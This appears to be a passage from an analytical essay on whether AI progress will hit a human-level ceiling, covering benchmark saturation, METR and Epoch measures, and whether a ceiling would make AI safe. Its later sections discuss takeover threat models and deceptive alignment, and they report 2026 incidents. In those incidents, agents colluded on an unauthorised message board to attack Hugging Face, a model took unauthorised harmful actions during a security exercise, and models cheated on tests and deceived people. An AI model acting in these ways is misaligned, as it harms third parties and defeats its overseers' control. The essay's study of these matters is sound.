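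Those estimates are very uncertain. The estimated floor for the Qwen3-VL series on the TreeBench test is 40%, but when Zhao and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of the images, the 95% interval ran from 0.1% to 52%. Another estimate, 46%, had an interval of only 44% to 48%, but it dropped to 38% when the team narrowed the range of exponents the software could try.

The difficulty is that a curve with a floor and a curve without one can be almost identical over the sizes anyone has tested. Compare these two invented formulas, with *N* in billions of weights:

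| Weights (billions) | 0.30 + 0.25/*N*⁰·⁴ | 0.528/*N*⁰·¹⁰⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 44% | 45% |
| 8 | 41% | 42% |
| 32 | 36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 12% |

The first formula has a floor of 30% and the second has none. They differ by at most about 1.3 points between 2 and 32 billion weights, the range of the Qwen3-VL series. The measurements for the two Qwen series typically missed the fitted curves by 2.6 points, so data of that quality couldn't be used to tell the formulas apart. Predictions also got worse towards the edge of the data. When Zhao and colleagues left out a middle-sized network and predicted its errors, their predictions were typically off by 4.5 points, compared with 7.4 when they left out the smallest or largest.

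Even a well-measured floor would apply only to a particular set-up. These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first, which is a serious handicap on reasoning tasks. Zhao and colleagues also found that in 31% of cases, a model series got a question right less than a fifth of the time across all the sizes and resolutions they tried. Some of those questions may be beyond the models, but a wrong answer in the key would produce the same pattern.

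### Checking a flat curve

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. A flat curve like this one needs to be examined before it can be called a ceiling.

When a curve is flat near the score for random guessing, models have usually made little progress on the test. When it is flat near the highest achievable score, the test has little room left to show improvement. That score may be well below 100%, and finding it requires reading the questions that models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the test. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 16.4% of the whole set, had checks that rejected working code. A model that solved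 every problem but couldn't guess what the faulty checks required would score at most about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was close to the limit.

Another check is whether a different test still shows a difference. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer programming tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on programming ability.

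An audit of a test gives only an approximate limit on scores. In July, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken as well. Some models have still scored above 70%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, either by luck or because they saw the solutions in training.

The meaning of a flat curve also depends on how old the models are and whether they could reason step by step, which is what finally raised scores on the first ARC puzzles. The evidence for a fitted floor depends on how far the curve extends beyond the largest model tested and on the floor's margin of error, since an interval that reaches almost to zero is no evidence of a floor.

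A flat curve would be good evidence of a ceiling if scores stayed well below the maximum possible with a corrected answer key, on several tests of the same skill and through several generations of models trained in different ways. The probability that the models assign to the right answer should have stopped rising too. To show that the ceiling was at the human level, researchers would also have to give people the same corrected questions.

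## How models compare with human experts, and how fast that is changing

A few studies have given people and models the same work. By late 2026, the models' results ranged from far above the experts' to well below them, depending on the task and on who the experts were.

### Mathematics and computer science

To solve a famous open problem, a model has to do what no one in the field has done. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach, but he recalls in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

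The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17.4 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would still fill more than a thousand pages.

People apparently contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its listed value. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Human researchers had found algorithms that need only about 2⁰·³⁹ⁿ steps, but according to the hypothesis, no algorithm could bring the exponent below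 some fixed fraction of *n*.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms for which that fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For example, an exponent of *n*/log₂ *n* is about 10% of *n* when there are a thousand variables and 5% when there are a million. Such an algorithm can still be far too slow to use, and the more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's.

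On at least two problems, a model has succeeded where a whole field had failed, with or without a mathematician guiding it. We can't infer from this how often models would succeed on other open problems, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they tried and failed to solve. The agents that Ansari and colleagues set to work on open problems in physics didn't fully solve any.

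### Physicians

Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases, then gave a diagnosis.

An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues, explains the set-up. The team gave each of 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine in full to a separate language model, which released a finding only when the physician or MAI-DxO asked for it. MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of five doctors. For instance, one keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the most likely one.

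The 21 physicians in the 2025 version got only 20% of the cases right, but the rules didn't let them look anything up, which is a serious handicap on rare diseases. For the version in *Science*, physicians had reference materials when they worked on the hard cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
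| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The journal chooses cases for their difficulty, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The model did much better than trained generalists, but the study didn't compare it with the best specialist for each disease. The model's lead also shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 on the more typical cases. Simulated patients answer questions in tidy text, while a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it.

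### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they think a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

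The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A second freelancer doing the same projects would sometimes do worse than the first, so the human level here is below 100%. The second freelancer would score 50% if the two were equally good and the judges never called a tie, but much higher if the judges accepted any competent job. The model's 41.3% is probably a fair way below the human level, but we can't tell how far without a score for a second freelancer. It is also an average over very different kinds of work. The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, writing and data, so a model may already match freelancers in some of these fields while failing at nearly everything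 in others.

### Tasks that need judgement

For its November update, METR tested models on work that no program can score, as well as on the usual software tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that no program can score.

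In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is well below usefulness. The comparison is also demanding, because METR's staff design evaluations for a living. Most programmers would probably fail to impress them too.

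The human level in late 2026 therefore depends on the work as much as on the people:

| Work | People in the comparison | Where models stand |
|---|---|---|
| Two famous open problems | The whole field | Above, with some human guidance on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Diagnosing simulated patients | Generalist physicians | Above |
| Freelance projects | The freelancer who did the job | Probably below |
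| Designing AI evaluations | Specialists at METR | Below |

### How the Epoch index works

To measure the pace, researchers need one scale that covers both old and new models. This is difficult because old models score close to zero on the new tests and new models score close to 100% on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index built from mathematics questions:

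chance of a correct answer = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. With *a* set to 0.1 for two invented questions, the formula gives

| Model's ability | Question of difficulty 130 | Question of difficulty 160 |
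|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 145 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 175 | 99% | 82% |

The software estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best reproduce the real scores. A model in the middle of the range links the old tests to the new ones because it gets some questions right on both. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

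Here are some of the scores that Epoch AI lists, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Released | Model | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

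GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, which was released almost two years earlier. Neither model reasons step by step before answering. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the best score rose 12.5 points in ten months. These gains fit the two trends of 6 and 14 points a year. But the uncertainty intervals are wide, so we can't tell from the index whether Claude Fable 5 is really better than GPT-5.5 Pro.

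The points themselves are partly a choice. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for every question, and we define a new ability *U* = e^(0.1θ) and a new difficulty *B* = e^(0.1*b*). The formula becomes

chance of a correct answer = *U* / (*U* + *B*)

which predicts exactly the same scores. But a model line that gains 14 points a year on the old scale now multiplies its ability by four each year. Steady progress has turned into exponential progress, with no change in the data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the general point that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but "twice as good" has no fixed meaning.

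This problem affects a sudden change of pace less. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. So the choice of units didn't produce the corner in 2024, although a change in the mix of tests could have contributed to it.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores on each of its four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the later scores. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line did best, so models kept improving at a steady rate but didn't speed up.

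### How METR measures time horizons

METR uses the length of a task as its measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits

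chance of success = σ(*k*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through both points predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. In practice the results are more uneven than a smooth curve suggests. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

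METR's formula has the same form as the Epoch index's, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, so a straight line on the index and a constant doubling time on METR's chart can describe the same progress.

The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new figures, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The revision doesn't seem to have distorted the scale much, since METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models and most results fell within the earlier margins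 of error.

However, multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons were in this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain why growth has been faster since and, if anything, it exaggerated the earlier growth.

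METR's human times are also uncertain. Some tasks have only a few timed attempts, and METR had to estimate times for tasks at which no human succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The estimated doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths.

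By 2026, there were also few test tasks left that the best models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

### Naam's comparison with real work

The strongest sceptical case is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam compared METR-style time horizons with records of how agents perform on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. He converted each model's score on the Epoch index into a time horizon and compared it with the horizon implied by the company's own data. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

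Naam also projected a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' estimates were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are less useful than the first pair. They are about four times as large because the projection isn't matched to the model each company was using. Also, 26.7 hours is well outside the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably at the time.

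According to OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also acknowledges its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46% figure, because a system that sometimes completes a job of several days may still fail at about half of those that take two to four hours. Fortune (2026) reports that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents worked for four to eight hours and succeeded.

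Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks are impossible. Outsiders can do little to check the objection about Anthropic because parts of METR's assessment are redacted.

Impossible tasks matter more than one might expect. Employees hand over ideas that turn out not to work, or describe what they want so badly that nobody could do it. METR removes such tasks from its tests. Here is what would happen to GPT-5's horizons if some share of the tasks, whatever their length, could not be done at all:

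| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 5% | 120 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10% | 104 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 88 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 73 minutes | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long, even though the model is no worse. Its 50% horizon falls by only about a third, so the 50% horizon is a better measure of ability on messy work. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. If GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons also applies to newer models, Naam's projection for OpenAI would be about 36 hours at 50% success. The gap between the projection and the estimate would then be about 17-fold instead of 33-fold, which is still very large.

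Differences in the human times could explain much of the rest. METR's professionals are new to each task, while OpenAI measures tasks by how long they take its own researchers, who know the code. In a small experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the software. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might therefore take a newcomer roughly 1 to 3.5 hours.

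Neither reply addresses Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, doubling a model's underlying horizon should double every figure in the table. People may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth. OpenAI reported in September that the agents were handling more complex work. Four months is also a short period over which to measure such a sensitive figure.

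Naam is right that a 26-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 26 hours of someone's job unsupervised. METR has long warned against that reading, partly because its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam's comparison shows a gap between two kinds of task, but not that progress on either has stopped.

### How past forecasts did

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was already $100 billion in July.

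Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Cotra's forecast also soon looked too low. In January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about half that length.

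Todd's results are consistent with Naam's. People underestimated how fast scores would rise on tests that a computer can mark, and some of them overestimated what that would mean for unsupervised work. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, implied an 80% horizon 111 times as long as the one Naam derived for OpenAI. Few people seem to have predicted the combination that turned out to be right, which was high scores with modest reliability.

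The record is also evidence against the repeated claims that a slowdown has begun, but not against a later slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of the rising cost of reinforcement learning, which is much the same reason Ord gives. That slowdown could still happen.

### Do the curves bend where models pass people?

If something about the human level held models back, progress should slow as they reach it. Neither of the two main measures can test this directly. The Epoch index has no human score for comparison. METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, but people have completed nearly all of its tasks, so a model that did them all would only have matched the people METR paid.

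Still, a slowdown would probably show in the indexes if it were common. Since late 2024, models have gone from well below experts to above them on many tests of mathematics, programming and science, and the best score on the Epoch index has kept rising at a steady rate. Progress in fields where people remain ahead could hide a slowdown elsewhere, but those fields have less weight in the index than mathematics and programming.

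The evidence is better on tasks with a clear human benchmark. Chess programs kept improving long after they passed the best human players. Models quickly passed the median human tester on ARC-AGI-3, and in mathematics they moved on to problems that no person had solved. Forecasting shows the closest thing to a slowdown. Bots gained more slowly on Metaculus's professional forecasters as they drew level with them, which could be a limit or just noise.

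Progress looks slowest on judgement and unsupervised work, where models are still below human experts. Success is hard to check in both areas. A ceiling at the human level would instead produce fast progress up to that level and little beyond it.

That also makes a future bend in the curve hard to interpret. METR's researchers score the evaluations that models design, and they can recognise a design about as good as their own. If a model produced a design that was much better for reasons they didn't understand, they might give it the same score or a lower one. The curve would then flatten at the researchers' own level, even if the models were still improving.

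## Would a ceiling make AI safe?

Suppose AI does stop at about the human level and stays there. People who expect this often add that AI would then be safe, or at least much safer. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. The worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines, require AI that can outthink humanity.
2. AI with a ceiling at or below the human level can't outthink humanity.

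If both premises are true, a ceiling rules out the worst outcomes. That doesn't show that AI would be safe, since many disasters fall short of extinction. The second premise is also ambiguous. It sounds obvious if it means one system matched against everyone alive, but the first premise is about what all the world's AI systems could do together.

A ceiling also can't be lower than the level of the models of late 2026, because those models already exist. So whether a ceiling would make AI safe depends partly on whether models like today's are safe.

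### Would a perfect imitator be dangerous?

The most careful defence covers only models that learn by copying people. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind, make it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so the better the training works, the less likely such behaviour becomes.

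Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator could still become dangerous. Three involve a part of the model that pursues goals of its own. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that predicting well sometimes requires choosing what to think about. The part of the model that chooses would have the goal of predicting well, and it could do that best by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. On the simplest account, its actions have no effects after the calculation ends, so it would have no reason to think it could affect anything outside.

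Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to imitate people making plans must contain a planner, which would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model only has to imitate human planning, and human planning is a bit lazy. Working out a plan is also different from carrying it out. A planner inside the model might list the emails needed to get some computers built, but the computers won't be built unless somebody sends the emails.

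The best known of the six is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, part of the model has its own goals and knows that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training doesn't change it, then acts on its goals after release. Cohen and Hutter think such a part would have no use for beliefs about what happens after the next weight update. During training, it would be useful only for approving the work of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should replace it with something simpler. They admit that this second reply depends on how the model is built and isn't conclusive.

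In the other three arguments, the model draws the wrong lesson from its data:

| Who proposed it | How the imitator goes wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2016 | It takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are sending it the data, and copies the "mistakes" they insert to gain influence here | Leaving the beings out gives a simpler explanation of the same data |
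| David Krueger, 2019 | It learns "achieve X" because that is simpler than "achieve X as a person would" | Nobody in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the data tell the two apart |
| Gwern Branwen, 2022 | It comes to read its own output as the start of a story about an AI that takes over, and continues the story | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works |

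These are good replies, though the main argument relies a little on humans having lacked the opportunity. No human has taken over the world, but none had a million loyal copies to help, and a model imitating someone who did would have no examples to follow. The claim that hardly anyone would accept extinction is stronger.

The bigger problem is that the leading models don't learn only by imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They consider those agents a real extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them. If reinforcement learning hit a ceiling near the human level, the models would still optimize for high scores, just less ably, so the argument that imitators are safe gives no reason to think these models are.

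### Lee's reasons for not fearing a takeover

In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suspected that AI would level off around the human level at many tasks, for reasons that apply to any kind of AI. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess has misled people. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so more computing power always improves play. Lee thinks most other work depends on knowledge. A physics student who reaches the limit of what is known after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180.

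Getting past that edge takes trial and error, which is slow and usually needs other people's help. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. Lee raised this with Bostrom, who replied that a cleverer designer could pick designs that need less testing, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them.

Lee also argues that knowledge is scattered. Rocket companies know about rockets, and armies know about weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI. He expects many AIs with different strengths, in an economy not too different from today's.

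Developments in mathematics since then have counted against his view, but mathematicians don't need laboratories. His point about trial and error still looks right for anything physical. The need for trial and error would slow down a takeover that required new weapons, though it would do less to stop one that relied on existing software, money and persuasion.

The prediction of many different AIs has held up less well, because businesses in very different industries now rent the same few general-purpose models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

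Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, so his case against a takeover doesn't depend much on a ceiling.

### How many copies could run at once

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than a person. His starting point, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it:

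10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The developer could use the computing power that trained the model to run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That number equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky took his figures from a forecast that predates ChatGPT, so the sum is worth redoing for language models as companies now build them. Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for each token, and using it takes about two. The size of the model cancels out, and the computing power that trained a model on *D* tokens can process another 3*D*. A copy that gets through 10 tokens a second, about three times the pace of speech, uses 315 million tokens a year. So the number of copies that can run for a year is

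3*D* / 315 million

| Training text | Copies, at 10 tokens a second | Copies, at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 143,000 | 14,300 |
| 820 trillion tokens (the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, at Chinchilla's ratio) | 7.8 million | 780,000 |

The last column is for a model that has to write ten times as much reasoning to keep up with a person. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which would raise the numbers, and the extra compute for long inputs and the time chips sit idle, which would lower them. The chips also remain after training, so if training took four months, they could keep three times as many copies running for as long as the owner paid for electricity.

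On these assumptions, Karnofsky's figure is at least 40 times too high, but 7.8 million workers who never sleep would still outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than three to one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also puts the number in the millions by about 2027, with the model working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

A million copies of one model would share its mistakes, like the 101 judges who all copied the same reference book, so they wouldn't think a million times better. But they could divide up the work, as large organisations of ordinary people do to achieve things that no individual could.

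The usual objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but replies that the AI systems could behave well while their numbers grew, persuade or pay people to rent computers for them, and act against humans only when they expected to win. He admits that this part is speculative. He also assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and are willing to work together, and leaves explaining why for later.

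So Karnofsky's argument gives no probability of a takeover, but it does undermine the second premise, because a ceiling on what each system can do isn't a ceiling on what they can all do together. The argument is weaker if the ceiling is low. If models were stuck well below the human level at long, unsupervised projects, even millions of them would leave most such projects unfinished.

### Obedient systems and lopsided ones

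None of this applies when people misuse a model that follows their instructions exactly. Amodei worries that terrorists could use such models to become far more effective, and that dictators or companies could use them to seize power. A ceiling at the level of human experts gives little protection against misuse, because part of our protection now is that experts are rare.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30,000 people in the world have the training to cause some kind of mass harm, and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.03. If a model gives 300 million people the same skill, without doing anything a trained person couldn't, the expected number rises to 300. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would leave three.

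A model can also have one dangerous skill that its overall level doesn't reveal. Stockfish's lopsided ability is harmless because it is confined to chess, but an equally lopsided ability in hacking wouldn't be harmless. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises tests of Anthropic's model by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises, and no model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

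That is expert-level work. But a program can often check whether an attack on a computer system has succeeded, which is what reinforcement learning needs, so hacking is one of the skills most likely to keep improving if progress stops on work that is harder to check. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders move faster.

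### The incidents of July 2026

Two events last summer give some idea of what models can do without being better than people overall. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful, unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while trying to complete an AISI security exercise.

The OpenAI agents are relevant to Karnofsky's assumption about coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, worked together over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Redwood Research, a safety group that took part in the investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent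 Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they pursued goals they couldn't have achieved individually.

One of the models in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly not able to outthink humanity. At the time, it still did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games in their standard set-up.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs. The institute had left internet access open and switched off safeguards that the public versions of such models have. It found no real-world harm from the actions. A person reviewing the agent's work stopped the most serious attempt. UK AISI says that in several cases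 harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

A cap on ability might not have prevented this. In a separate analysis, UK AISI found that every model it looked at tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute concluded that the way developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. More capable models can, however, do more damage when they misbehave.

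*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So the trouble wasn't simply that it couldn't tell right from wrong. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces, which may be a fair objection but is not reassuring.

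Still, these incidents fell very far short of extinction. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The incidents and findings from 2026 are strong evidence that models at this level are not harmless, but much weaker evidence about whether they could cause the worst outcomes.

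### What happens after a ceiling

A ceiling would apply only to a particular method, and researchers would start looking for another method as soon as they believed the ceiling was real. That is why Byrnes's doubts about language models don't reassure him.

The next method might arrive when computing power is plentiful. Karnofsky describes a world with many computers and few human-level systems as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year for five years, they would end up about 98 times as high. Whoever found the new method could then run enormous numbers of copies at once, and go from nothing to a large population of capable systems with little warning. But if AI had stopped improving, investors might well stop paying for that growth, so there could be much less computing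 power than in this projection.

However, a plateau would give people time to learn. In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky discusses research that tries to understand a model's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving people. He expected at least basic success if transformative AI was several decades away, but put the chance at around 50/50 if it was less than ten years away. By that estimate, a long plateau would help a great deal. Researchers could also study the same generation of models for years, whereas now a new one replaces it within months.

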